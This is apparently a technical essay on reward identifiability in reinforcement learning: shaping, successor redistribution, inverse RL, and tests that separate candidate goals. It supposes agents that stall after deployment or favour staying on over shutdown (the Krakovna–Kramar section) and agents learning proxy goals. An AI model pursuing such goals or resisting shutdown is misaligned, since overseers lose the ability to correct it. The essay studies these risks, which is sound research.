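**Constant shifts** are also harmless, but only if the process never ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c / (γ − 1). But shaping requires a potential of 0 at the end of an episode, and a constant shift breaks this rule.

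In the two-button environment every episode lasts two steps, so adding c to the reward at every step raises the return by 1.9c whichever button the agent presses. Now add a third button that does nothing and leaves the agent in S. Waiting there forever is worth 10c, and pressing a is worth 0.9 + 1.9c. If c is greater than 1/9, waiting is worth more and the agent never finishes. An agent that gets a small bonus for every step could therefore behave perfectly in training and then stall once waiting became possible. Most trained agents work in episodes that end, so a tester shouldn't treat the zero point of a reward as arbitrary.

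Potential shaping can look like a change of goal. The candidate "values L" gives a reward of 1 for leaving L. Shaping it with a potential of 1 in L and 0 elsewhere produces a reward of 0.9 for arriving in L and 0 for leaving. If someone rewired the buttons so that b led to L, an agent with either reward would press b. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping preserves optimal behavior whatever the dynamics.

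The candidate "likes pressing a" makes one further change to the reward. It gives 0.9 for pressing a wherever that leads, so after the rewiring the agent would still press a and end up in R. This change is a **successor redistribution**, because it affects the reward only on transitions that never happen under the original wiring. Neither change is visible in training, but only the redistribution could later send the agent to the wrong room.

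Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the training reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the light behave identically. The training record does contain enough information to tell the goals apart, since the reward arrives ten seconds after the press and so must come from the lamp. But training does not use this information to choose between the two agents. Hubinger and colleagues write the process as one maximization inside another:

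training chooses the weights whose policy scores highest on the training reward

the agent chooses the policy that scores highest on its own objective

The agent's objective affects its training score only through its policy. The problem has therefore been called "partially analogous" to ambiguity in reward learning, which arises because the data do not single out one reward. In training, the agent's objective can remain ambiguous even when the data do single out one reward.

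Rewards on **unreachable transitions** do not affect an agent's training score, however long training lasts. In practice, a developer has to worry about the larger category of states that the agent could reach but did not visit in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies the consequences of leaving rewards in these states unconstrained. Its "training-compatible goal set" contains the rewards that favour the trained agent's own actions in every state visited during training. This set is closer to the observer's set than to the passing set, despite its name, because it is defined by what the agent does and not by which policies would have passed.

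They then consider an agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or move among states it can revisit. All rewards are at least 0. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can receive a revisited state's reward many times. If a compatible reward function makes shutting down the best choice, the shutdown state must therefore have a higher reward than any state whose discounted visits can total more than one. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these states makes staying on the better choice. If there are n such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions therefore favour staying on, or 90 per cent if n is 9.

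The argument depends on the swapped rewards still fitting the training behaviour. They do if the agent could not have reached the new states from the training ones, as when a video game agent has only played levels with a coin in one place. They may not if an unvisited state is one action away. For example, if the agent never visited R while training in the two-button environment, a swap that moved a reward of 5 into R would make pressing b worthwhile, which contradicts the agent's habit of pressing a. The rewards of unvisited states can be changed without contradicting the training behaviour only if they give the agent no reason to go there.

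**Other optimality-preserving changes** include the reward of ½ in the study. The sticking door would reveal that difference. Unlike the other changes in the table, these can also alter the passing set when training is imperfect, even though the optimal policies stay the same. If the developer trained on "kitchen 1, elsewhere 0", a robot that stayed in the study would fall short of the best possible score by 2.81. If she trained on "kitchen 1, study ½, hall 0", the same robot would score 2.5 out of a possible 3.44, a shortfall of 0.94. The best policy is the same in both cases, but a developer with a tolerance of 1 would pass the robot only in the second. Shaping does not have this effect, because it lowers every policy's score by the same amount.

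### Why shaping still affects learning

Shaping leaves the passing set unchanged for finished policies. But a learner that is still exploring has only rough estimates of how good each action is, and shaping changes those estimates.

In *Q-learning*, a standard training algorithm, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the estimate:

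Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards, and the other receives the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every action in state s.

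Suppose both learners have the same experiences. The shaped reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) inside the square brackets. For the learner with the head start, the estimate for the next state adds γΦ(s′), and subtracting the current estimate adds −Φ(s). These extra terms are identical, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. By induction this holds at every step, so the two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. Wiewiora concludes that the learners behave identically under almost all the action-selection rules in common use.

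The two-button environment shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the learning rate is ½ and all estimates start at 0. With the original reward, pressing either button gives a reward of 0. The learner's estimate for a rises to 0.225 only after it presses a, collects the reward in L and presses a again. If we shape the reward with the potentials used earlier (0.9 for S, 1 for L and 0 for R), pressing b gives a reward of −0.9. A single press then lowers the learner's estimate for b to −0.45, and the learner prefers a from then on.

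In that case shaping only speeds up learning, but it can also decide which optimal policy the agent learns. Suppose again that leaving either room gives a reward of 1, so that both buttons are equally good, and that the potentials are unchanged. The learner's estimate for a stays at 0. Its estimate for b falls to −0.45 after one press. If the learner goes on exploring, the estimate for b climbs back towards 0 but never reaches it, so the learner always prefers a. If the potentials of L and R were swapped, it would always prefer b. The two shaped rewards have the same optimal policies and the same passing set, but they produce agents that go to different rooms. A tester who assumed that each agent cared only about the rooms would conclude that one wants to be in L and the other in R.

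The same sensitivity to initial estimates appears in larger environments. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal values as potentials. This should be the best possible hint, since every optimal action then gives a reward of 0 and every other action gives less. Agents with initial estimates of 0 learned quickly, but those with initial estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the initial estimates are too high, an agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can identify the good ones. If they are too low, it may settle on the first poor action it tries, because that action already looks better than the untried ones. Wiewiora also warns that low initial estimates can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

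The effect can disappear with enough training if only one policy is best. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues note in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that repeated exact updates lead to the same soft-optimal values from any bounded starting estimates. If two rooms are equally good, a soft-optimal learner would eventually press each button half the time, whatever hints it had received.

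Müller and Kudenko point out that Wiewiora's equivalence fails if the potentials change during training, although the best policy stays the same. The equivalence is also limited to algorithms that estimate values. Shaping would not affect a learner that followed the exact gradient of its expected score, because subtracting the same amount from every policy's score leaves the gradient unchanged. Real policy-gradient algorithms estimate the gradient from samples, and shaping changes how noisy those estimates are. Successor redistribution also changes the noise, because its gains and losses cancel only on average.

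### What chooses among the objectives that pass

The theorems describe which objectives are equivalent, and the training score determines which ones pass. Which of the passing objectives the agent acquires also depends on the starting point, the order of experiences and the learning algorithm's inductive biases. The two-button learner settled on a room because of a hint, which is a very simple example of such a bias.

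Hubinger and colleagues describe several biases that could matter in neural networks. Training algorithms mostly improve a system in small steps, so training may fail to reach an objective if every path to it passes through systems that score badly. Networks also tend to learn simple functions. A bias towards speed would favour objectives that take less computation to pursue. An agent that values L has to work out which button leads there, while an agent that values pressing button a does not, because training has in effect done that planning in advance and stored the result as a goal.

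In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give reward more often. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. A developer who selects the highest-scoring agent may therefore be selecting for a proxy, even when the training reward is exactly what she intended.

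These arguments make some objectives more plausible than others, but we cannot yet use them to predict which one an agent will acquire. The online essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* says the core problem is the lack of any formal connection between the training objective and the learned one. Its author finds no good reason to think that a preference for short or fast programs would exclude unwanted goals. For example, a program that has to predict a world full of goal-directed agents already needs some way to represent goals and plans, so having an unwanted goal might add very little to its length.

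Krakovna and Kramar avoid the question by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set, a simplifying assumption they would like later work to relax. Their figure of n/(n + 1) comes from counting compatible rewards, and it is a probability only if training has no relevant bias. A strong bias, such as one towards goals that treat shutdown like any other end of an episode, could completely change the probability even if the compatible set stayed the same.

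### Inferring a reward from the agent's updates

A developer usually has more than the finished agent, because she can save copies of it throughout training. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer a reward from such a sequence of policies. Their example is a driver learning a new circuit. The driver's early laps include dangerous situations that an expert would never get into, and these can show an observer which states to avoid.

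Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "is in the kitchen". Let ω be the unknown weights, θ the parameters of the learner's policy, and ψ(θ) the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. The learner's expected score is then the weighted sum of the entries of ψ(θ). If the learner follows the gradient of this score, each update is

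θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + α(t) × ∇ψ(θ(t)) × ω

An observer who knows the parameters, the learning rates α(t) and the gradients ∇ψ can find the weights ω by a least-squares fit to all the updates together.

Suppose the two-button agent has a single parameter θ and presses a with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). If the agent receives reward w for leaving L and no other reward, the gradient of its score is 0.9 × p × (1 − p) × w. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1, the first update moves θ to 0.225 when w is 1 and to 0.45 when w is 2. We can therefore infer the size of the reward from the updates, but we could not infer it from an optimal final policy.

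Other ambiguities remain. If pressing a also gives reward u, the update depends only on the sum 0.9w + u, so the observer still can't tell "values L" from "likes pressing a". Ramponi and colleagues' closed-form solution requires a matrix of gradients to have full rank, and in this example it does not. More generally, exact gradient updates can never reveal potential shaping, because shaping does not affect them. And if the observer doesn't know the learning rate, doubling the reward looks the same as doubling the rate.

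A realistic observer sees only trajectories, so she must also estimate the policies and gradients. Ramponi and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated gradients can bias the inferred reward. In theory, watching more updates does not remove this bias, although the bias had little effect in their experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted features with a neural network, which can represent a wider range of rewards. Its method estimates the changing policy by grouping trajectories from neighbouring episodes. Larger groups provide more data but mix policies that differ more, so the method works best when the agent changes slowly. The observer must also know the learning rate.

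Both groups describe their aim as inferring the learner's "intentions". This makes sense for a driver, who adjusts her own driving towards what she wants, but a network's updates come from the developer's algorithm, which calculates them from the training reward. If the vacuum cleaner already values the study at ½, the next update still changes its weights in whatever direction earns more reward in the kitchen. An observer who analysed that update correctly would recover the kitchen reward, and she would get the same answer at every stage of training, whatever objective the vacuum cleaner had acquired.

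The developer already knows that reward, so she learns nothing new from the method about what her agent is pursuing. The method could be more useful to an outside auditor who has saved copies of the agent but not the code that calculated its reward. In principle, the auditor could check whether the updates match the reward the developer says she used. Sivakumar and colleagues tested their method only on simple motion-planning problems, which are very different from that kind of audit.

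## Predicting behaviour when the dynamics change

A developer may care less about her agent's goal than about what the agent will do when its environment changes, for example when a door starts to stick. For each objective that fits the training record, she can solve for the best policy in the new environment and check whether these policies agree. This assumes that the agent knows about the change, because an agent that still believed in the old dynamics would keep following its old policy whatever its goal.

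### Which changes to the reward stay harmless

Positive scaling and potential shaping are harmless under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Along any path, the gains and losses from shaping cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the probability of each path doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate conclude that, whatever the dynamics, shaping doesn't change how much better one action is than another. Conversely, they prove that if two rewards give the same preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories, they differ only by shaping and positive scaling.

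Within one known environment, more changes to the reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment if and only if they differ only by scaling, shaping and successor redistribution.

Redistributing reward between an action's possible outcomes usually stops being harmless when the odds of those outcomes change, but there are exceptions. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for heading from the hall to the kitchen. It gets 1 if it reaches the kitchen and ½ if it catches on the rug. If we swap the two rewards, the robot still does best by making as many attempts as it can, as early as it can, whatever the odds.

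Shaping still preserves the optimal policy under new dynamics only if we write the reward as a function that includes the next state, because the shaping term γΦ(s′) depends on it. If we instead average over next states to get one number for each state and action, that number includes the potentials of the states the action led to under the old dynamics.

The two-button environment shows the difference. An agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving L, and we shape its reward with the same potentials as before (0.9 for S, 1 for L and 0 for R). Someone then swaps the wires, so that a leads to R and b leads to L. The table gives the total value of each button after the swap.

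| Reward | Press a (now leads to R) | Press b (now leads to L) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | b |
| Shaped, one number per next state | −0.9 | 0 | b |
| Shaped, one number per action | 0 | −0.9 | a |

The candidate reward "dislikes pressing b" fitted the training behaviour perfectly, but an agent with that reward goes to R and earns nothing under the original reward.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this problem in practical algorithms. They show that a simple version of their method converges to a reward that scores each action by how much worse it is than the best action *in the training environment*. In several of their experiments, this reward only encouraged an agent to copy the expert and did not produce good behaviour after the environment changed.

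For the soft-optimal agent, the candidates' predictions differ in the same way. In training, that agent pressed a with probability 0.711. After the swap, "values L" and "avoids R" predict 0.289, while the other three candidates still predict 0.711.

These five candidates are not the only ones. Let d be f(L) − f(R), the agent's preference for leaving L over leaving R. To match the training behaviour, a candidate must have f(a) − f(b) = 0.9 − 0.9d. After the swap, the log-odds of pressing a are therefore 0.9 − 1.8d. Since d can be any number, for each probability between 0 and 1 there is a candidate that gives that probability of pressing a.

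### A different discount factor

Shaping that preserves the optimal policy under one discount factor can change it under another. This matters when someone infers a reward from one agent and uses it to train another with a higher discount factor. It also matters for predicting a trained agent's behaviour, because the agent's own discount factor may differ from the one in the training algorithm.

We return to the agent that gets 1 for leaving L, with the original wiring restored, and shape its reward with potentials of 0 for S, 0 for L and 2 for R. At a discount factor of 0.9, pressing b gives an immediate reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and leaving R gives −2. The −2 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −1.8 and cancels the 1.8. Pressing a is still worth 0.9 and pressing b is still worth 0.

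At a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty counts for only 1. Pressing b is then worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and pressing a is worth 0.5, so the agent goes to R. An agent with the unshaped reward would still go to L. Making the reward depend on the next state does not fix this error, because it comes from the discounting and not from where the buttons lead.

If R has a potential of X and the new discount factor is γ′, the error in the value of pressing b is (0.9 − γ′)X. A tiny change in the discount factor can therefore reverse the agent's choice if X is large enough. When γ′ is 0.89, X must exceed 89. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour does not reveal shaping, it cannot guarantee the right optimal policy at any other discount factor, except in an environment where no action affects what happens next.

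### How far apart the candidates can be

Successor redistribution is a bigger problem than shaping. The robot's training behaviour in the flat stays the same if it receives an extra reward of x for getting from the hall to the kitchen and −3x for catching on the rug, because the two average out to 0.

Now the kitchen door sticks, and only one attempt in ten succeeds. The average reward for a push becomes 0.1x − 2.7x = −2.6x. If x is 1, the average is −2.6, and the robot gives up on the kitchen. If x is −1, the average is 2.6, and the robot would rather stand at the stuck door than be in the kitchen. We can make the average reward any number by choosing x.

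Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in general. Whatever the original reward was, we can choose any number for each combination of state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and some successor redistribution of the reward will have exactly those numbers as its averages under the new dynamics. If the dynamics change everywhere, the training behaviour places no constraint on the new behaviour. Their result applies to any evidence that an observer could compute from Q-values, including all the kinds of policy discussed so far. They mention training in a simulator as a practical case, since a simulator's dynamics usually differ slightly from those of the real world.

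Skalse and Abate later measured how large the disagreement can be. Their measure of distance between two rewards is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment and 1, the maximum, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that the set of rewards fitting an agent's behaviour has a diameter of 1 under any other dynamics, even if the new dynamics differ only very slightly and in only one state.

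They illustrate this with a slippery grid. In training, an agent that steps right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they encourage stepping right equally. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward still encourages stepping right and the second discourages it.

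A small change in the odds can have a large effect only if the rewards are large. If the chance of getting into the kitchen fell from 0.75 to 0.74, the average reward per push would be only −0.04x, so x would have to be 65 for the average to reach −2.6. Such a candidate still counts under the theorems because they set no limit on reward size.

### What depends on the next state

Redistribution is possible only when the reward depends on the next state, and Skalse and colleagues say that their strong result relies on rewards of this kind. But restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action does not guarantee correct predictions. Skalse and Abate point out that averaging a shaped reward over the next states produces another reward of this simpler kind. "Values L" and "likes pressing a" are both such rewards, and they imply different behaviour once someone swaps the wires.

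The restriction does rule out many overall patterns of behaviour. For a soft-optimal agent in a never-ending environment with n states and k actions, the training policy determines the reward except for n free numbers. One of these only adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. The policy in a new environment consists of n × (k − 1) numbers, but it depends on at most n − 1 free numbers. With 100 states and 10 actions, the policy consists of 900 numbers and depends on at most 99 free ones. So although the observer may be unable to predict any single choice, seeing some choices in the new environment would tell her a great deal about the others.

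A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-button environment, this fixes d at 1, so every remaining candidate predicts that the agent will press a with probability 0.289 after the swap.

Fu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the true reward and the inferred reward both depend only on the state, the agent is soft-optimal, and the training dynamics are decomposable, then the inferred reward gives the right policy under all dynamics. Dynamics are decomposable if we can recover a function of the current state and a function of the next state from their sum alone. A never-ending environment meets this condition if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is, as in the flat.

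The two-button environment does not satisfy the condition. Every episode visits S once and then one of the rooms, so changing the reward for being in S has no effect on behaviour. The swap does not expose this ambiguity, but adding a third button that left the agent in S would.

Fu and colleagues find a state-only reward in practice by training a model of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h can account for any shaping, so g can represent the reward without it. The rewards they learned this way still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in environments that differed considerably from the training environment.

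They also state that a reward giving the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. As worded, this cannot be right, because the shaped reward with one number per next state gives the right policy under all dynamics and depends on more than the state. The claim does hold for rewards that depend only on state and action, provided the true reward depends only on the state. If every action leads to the same next state, all actions are equally good under the true reward, so the inferred reward must treat them equally too.

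Fu and colleagues' positive result does not help with an agent that is simply optimal. The robot that values the study at ½ and the robot that values only the kitchen both have state-only rewards, but they behave differently when the door sticks. Fu and colleagues can separate such rewards because a soft-optimal agent's mistakes reveal how much it values each room.

### Small changes in the dynamics

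An observer who knows that the agent's rewards are bounded can predict more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward inferred from one soft-optimal agent works nearly as well as the true reward if the dynamics change only slightly. They assume that rewards depend on state and action and lie within a bounded set.

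Their argument is geometric. A reward in the two-button environment is a point with four coordinates, f(a), f(b), f(L) and f(R). The candidates all satisfy the equation f(a) − f(b) + 0.9f(L) − 0.9f(R) = 0.9, so they form a flat, three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional space. Shaping moves a reward within its slice. New dynamics change the coefficients in the equation, which tilts the slices. If the tilt is slight, two candidates from the same old slice lie in new slices that are close together, unless the candidates are far apart.

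*Principal angles* measure this tilt. The first principal angle between two flat spaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. An open door and its frame share the line of the hinge, so their first principal angle is 0, and their second is the angle at which the door stands open. For two sets of dynamics in a never-ending environment, the first angle is always 0, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour under either.

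In the two-button environment, swapping the wires tilts the slices by 84 degrees. If each button leads to the wrong room 1 per cent of the time, the slices tilt by only about 0.6 degrees.

The theorem concerns someone who infers a reward from the agent, computes the best soft-optimal policy for it under the new dynamics, and uses that policy in place of the ideal one. By the agent's true reward, the loss is at most

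(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² × sin²θ }

Here θ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the greatest distance between two rewards in the bounded set. The number ε̂ is how far the observed behaviour falls short of optimal under the inferred reward, and it is above zero when data are limited. The constants η and σ depend on the environment and on how random the agent is.

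These guarantees can be weak in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that sin θ is at most the product of γ/(1 − γ), the size of the change in the dynamics, and a factor that depends on the numbers of states and actions. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the bound is useful only for tiny changes. With the usual bonus for randomness, the effect of limited data can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The theorem also requires every policy to visit every state at least occasionally.

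In a small environment, we can calculate the range of predictions directly, without the theorem. The table shows this range for the soft-optimal two-button agent, with every reward limited to between 0 and 1. It gives the probability of pressing a, in per cent, when each button has some chance of leading to the wrong room. If that chance is 100 per cent, the change is the same as the swap.

| Chance of the wrong room | "Values L" | "Likes pressing a" | All candidates, reward on state and action | All candidates, reward also on next state |
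|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| 1% | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.7 to 71.1 | 70.5 to 71.1 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 to 71.5 | 65.0 to 71.5 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 71.1 | 50.0 to 73.1 | 37.8 to 73.1 |
| 100% | 28.9 | 71.1 | 28.9 to 75.0 | 13.0 to 75.0 |

If the buttons go wrong one time in ten, the observer can safely predict that the agent will press button a about two thirds of the time or slightly more, without knowing whether it cares about the room or the button. After a full swap, she can't predict which button the agent will favour. Letting the reward depend on the next state widens the range, but not enough to undermine the prediction for the one-in-ten case.

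These figures don't contradict the theorem that the candidates are always as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and measure only whether two rewards rank policies differently, however little the difference matters. With a 1 per cent chance of the wrong room, a candidate must have d above 50 to prefer b. An agent with such a reward would gain over 50 more from leaving L than from leaving R, and would dislike pressing a almost exactly enough to offset this. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case and suggest narrowing it to the rewards an observer thinks likely, such as simple or sparse ones. An observer who does this needs a reason to think the agent's goals are of that kind.

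Limiting the size of the rewards does not make predictions about an optimal agent reliable when the dynamics change. Suppose the agent gets 1 for leaving L, 0.89 for pressing b and 0 for everything else. In training it always presses a, because pressing a is worth 0.9 and pressing b is worth 0.89. If each button then leads to the wrong room 1 per cent of the time, pressing a is worth 0.891 and pressing b is worth 0.899, so the agent always presses b. Its training behaviour did not show how close the two values were. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for agents without a bonus for randomness.

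### Which counterfactuals have a single answer

Economists face the same problem with *counterfactuals*, their term for predictions of an untried policy's effects. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, name two difficulties that arise in all models of forward-looking agents: identifying the discount factor, and the bias from normalizing payoffs, as an anchor action does. But a counterfactual can have a single answer even when the data don't uniquely determine the payoffs. For a soft-optimal agent, we can find such cases by checking whether shaping the reward would change the answer.

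A known bonus or charge is one such case, if the dynamics stay the same. If the two-button agent is offered an extra 1 for pressing *b*, the log-odds of pressing *a* rather than *b* fall from 0.9 to −0.1 under every candidate, so they all predict that it will press *a* 47.5 per cent of the time. Economists can likewise predict how Danish car owners will respond to a new tax without knowing what the owners ultimately want from a car, provided they know how much reward a krone is worth to the owners and cars wear out at the same rate as before.

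Removing an action is also safe. Two rewards that differ by shaping still differ by the same shaping afterwards, so they predict the same choices among the remaining actions.

The predictions differ when the change is proportional. If someone doubled whatever the agent gets for leaving L, "values L" would predict an 85.8 per cent chance of pressing a, and "likes pressing a" would still predict 71.1 per cent. To choose between them, the observer would need to know how much of the agent's reward comes from L, which its behaviour does not determine. New dynamics raise the same difficulty because they change how much each action contributes to later rewards.

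None of this applies to an agent that always takes the best action. Its behaviour does not show whether a bonus of 1 would be enough to change its choice, or what it would do if the option it currently takes were removed.

The answers for a soft-optimal agent also depend on the exact form of its randomness. Economists often choose the distribution of the private shocks in their models to make the calculations easy. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) consider every distribution within a chosen distance of this one and compute the smallest and largest values the counterfactual can take. They apply the method to dynamic discrete choice models, among others. A tester could use the same approach to check whether a prediction about a trained agent depends on the soft-optimal formula being exactly right.

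### Better estimates do not remove the ambiguity

After choosing one candidate reward, an analyst still has to estimate it from limited data and then plan with it under the new dynamics. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in the estimated reward affect planning when the dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness may all differ between the two environments.

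Hao and colleagues solve the Bellman equations for the training and new environments together. Their method is called minimax because it chooses values that minimize a penalty for violating the equations, and test functions that maximize that penalty. The obvious alternative, estimating the reward first and then treating it as exact, carries any error in fitting the training environment's equation directly into the plan. Solving the equations jointly cancels the leading effect of that error, although errors in estimating either environment's dynamics remain.

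They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment choices. The expert episodes came from the original simulator, but the plan was for a version in which patients responded differently. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method reduced the average squared error in the states' values from 83.38 to 6.74. The resulting treatment policy's shortfall from the best possible policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

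Both methods first choose one candidate by fixing part of the reward, here the reward for giving no treatment. Hao and colleagues say that they are not trying to resolve the ambiguity. In the two-button environment, an analyst who sets the reward for leaving L to 0 will get "likes pressing a" and predict that the agent presses a 71.1 per cent of the time after the swap. If she sets it to 1 instead, she will get "values L" and predict 28.9 per cent. A better method would make either prediction more precise, but she still would not know which one is right.

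### What a developer can predict about a trained agent

Training behaviour alone is not enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment when the objectives that fit it imply different behaviour there. Knowing the training reward as well is still not enough, because if an objective passes training, so does every successor redistribution of it. A developer who makes a firm prediction in such a case is relying on something else, such as an assumption about which goals training tends to produce or a test in a different environment.

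When several candidate rewards fit the agent's behaviour, someone who has to act anyway can work out the largest loss each option could bring under any of them, then choose the option for which that loss is smallest. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes this rule for any use of an inferred reward, including planning under new dynamics.

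Suppose the developer has to choose a button for the agent after the swap, and the only candidate goals are "values L" and "likes pressing a". Pressing b would lose 0.9 if the agent likes pressing a, and pressing a would lose 0.9 if it values L. Tossing a coin loses 0.45 on average under either goal, which is the smallest average loss she can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. In the original environment it would be 0, since pressing a is best under both goals. They have an efficient algorithm only for comparing two given policies, so the general rule may be hard to apply in a large environment.

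The developer can sometimes predict the agent's behaviour without knowing its goal, because all the candidate goals lead to the same behaviour. For instance, if the dynamics change only in states the agent cannot reach from its current state, its known policy still applies. A robot that cannot climb stairs will behave the same way after a new lock is fitted to the attic.

Some changes that the agent can reach are also safe, but only in one direction. Let p be the chance that a move in the flat succeeds, and suppose that the robot is optimal and its reward depends only on the room. Always heading for the kitchen is then optimal if f(hall) ≤ f(kitchen) and

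f(study) ≤ [ f(hall) + 4p × f(kitchen) ] / (1 + 4p)

With p = ¾, these are the conditions found earlier for the original flat. The right-hand side of the second condition is an average of the rewards in the hall and the kitchen, and raising p gives more weight to the kitchen. The kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hall's, so raising p never lowers the limit on the study's reward. Every reward function that fitted the robot's training behaviour therefore still makes heading for the kitchen optimal if someone removes the rug and all moves succeed.

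Making the rug worse can change the robot's behaviour. If p falls to ½, the limit for a robot that values the kitchen at 1 and the hall at 0 drops from ¾ to ⅔. A robot that valued the study at 0.7 would have left it throughout training, but would now stay there.

Even the safe direction depends on the assumption about the reward. Suppose the robot also loses 10 whenever it gets from the hall into the kitchen and gains 30 whenever it catches on the rug while trying. These average out to 0 in training, so it would have headed for the kitchen like the others. Without the rug, it would only lose the 10, so it would never go in.

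## Choosing test environments that tell candidate goals apart

A well-chosen test can separate goals that produced identical behaviour throughout training. For example, a tester can remove the rug and see whether the robot still enters the kitchen. Such a test changes only the agent's surroundings, whereas adding new environments to training can change what the agent pursues.

### One swap and two equations

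Take the soft-optimal two-button agent, which pressed a with probability 0.711 in training. Let x = f(a) − f(b) be how much more it likes pressing a than pressing b, and let y = 0.9 × [f(L) − f(R)] be the discounted difference in value between the rooms. Under the training wiring, the log-odds of pressing a are x + y. With the wires swapped, they are x − y. If the tester measures log-odds of m after the swap, she has two equations:

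x + y = 0.9

x − y = m

Adding and subtracting them gives x = (0.9 + m)/2 and y = (0.9 − m)/2.

If the agent now presses a with probability 0.289, then m = −0.9, so x = 0 and y = 0.9, which means the agent cares only about the rooms. If it presses a half the time, then m = 0 and x = y = 0.45, so half of its preference in training came from the button and half from the room. If it still presses a with probability 0.711, it cares only about the button.

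An agent that always takes its best option gives the tester less information. If it switches to b after the swap, she learns that y is greater than x but not by how much. She can learn more by varying the probability e that each button leads to the wrong room. The agent prefers a as long as x + (1 − 2e)y is positive, so the value of e at which it switches to b gives the ratio of x to y, but not their absolute sizes.

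For both kinds of agent, the swap can't distinguish "values L" from "avoids R", because both goals have x = 0 and y = 0.9 and so predict the same behaviour under either wiring. The tester can separate them by rewiring b to end the episode at once. A soft-optimal agent that values L would then press a with probability 0.711, and one that avoids R would press each button half the time.

### When the tester can build any environment

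Amin and Singh studied how much a tester can learn by choosing the environments for an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. No test can reveal differences of scale or shift, but they proved that any two rewards that differ in another way lead to different behaviour in at least one environment. A tester who can choose the dynamics freely can therefore eliminate all experimental unidentifiability, although a constant reward will still fit every test.

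The algorithm has two stages. The tester first looks for the state with the highest reward. She pairs the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay or move to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidate states. She finds the state with the lowest reward in the same way.

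In the second stage, she makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, one action keeps the agent where it is. The other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. An agent that takes the gamble values its current state at no more than

α × (lowest reward) + (1 − α) × (highest reward)

The experimenter adjusts α separately for each state and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible values each time. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept. With 100 states and an error of 1 per cent of the range, about 20 experiments are enough.

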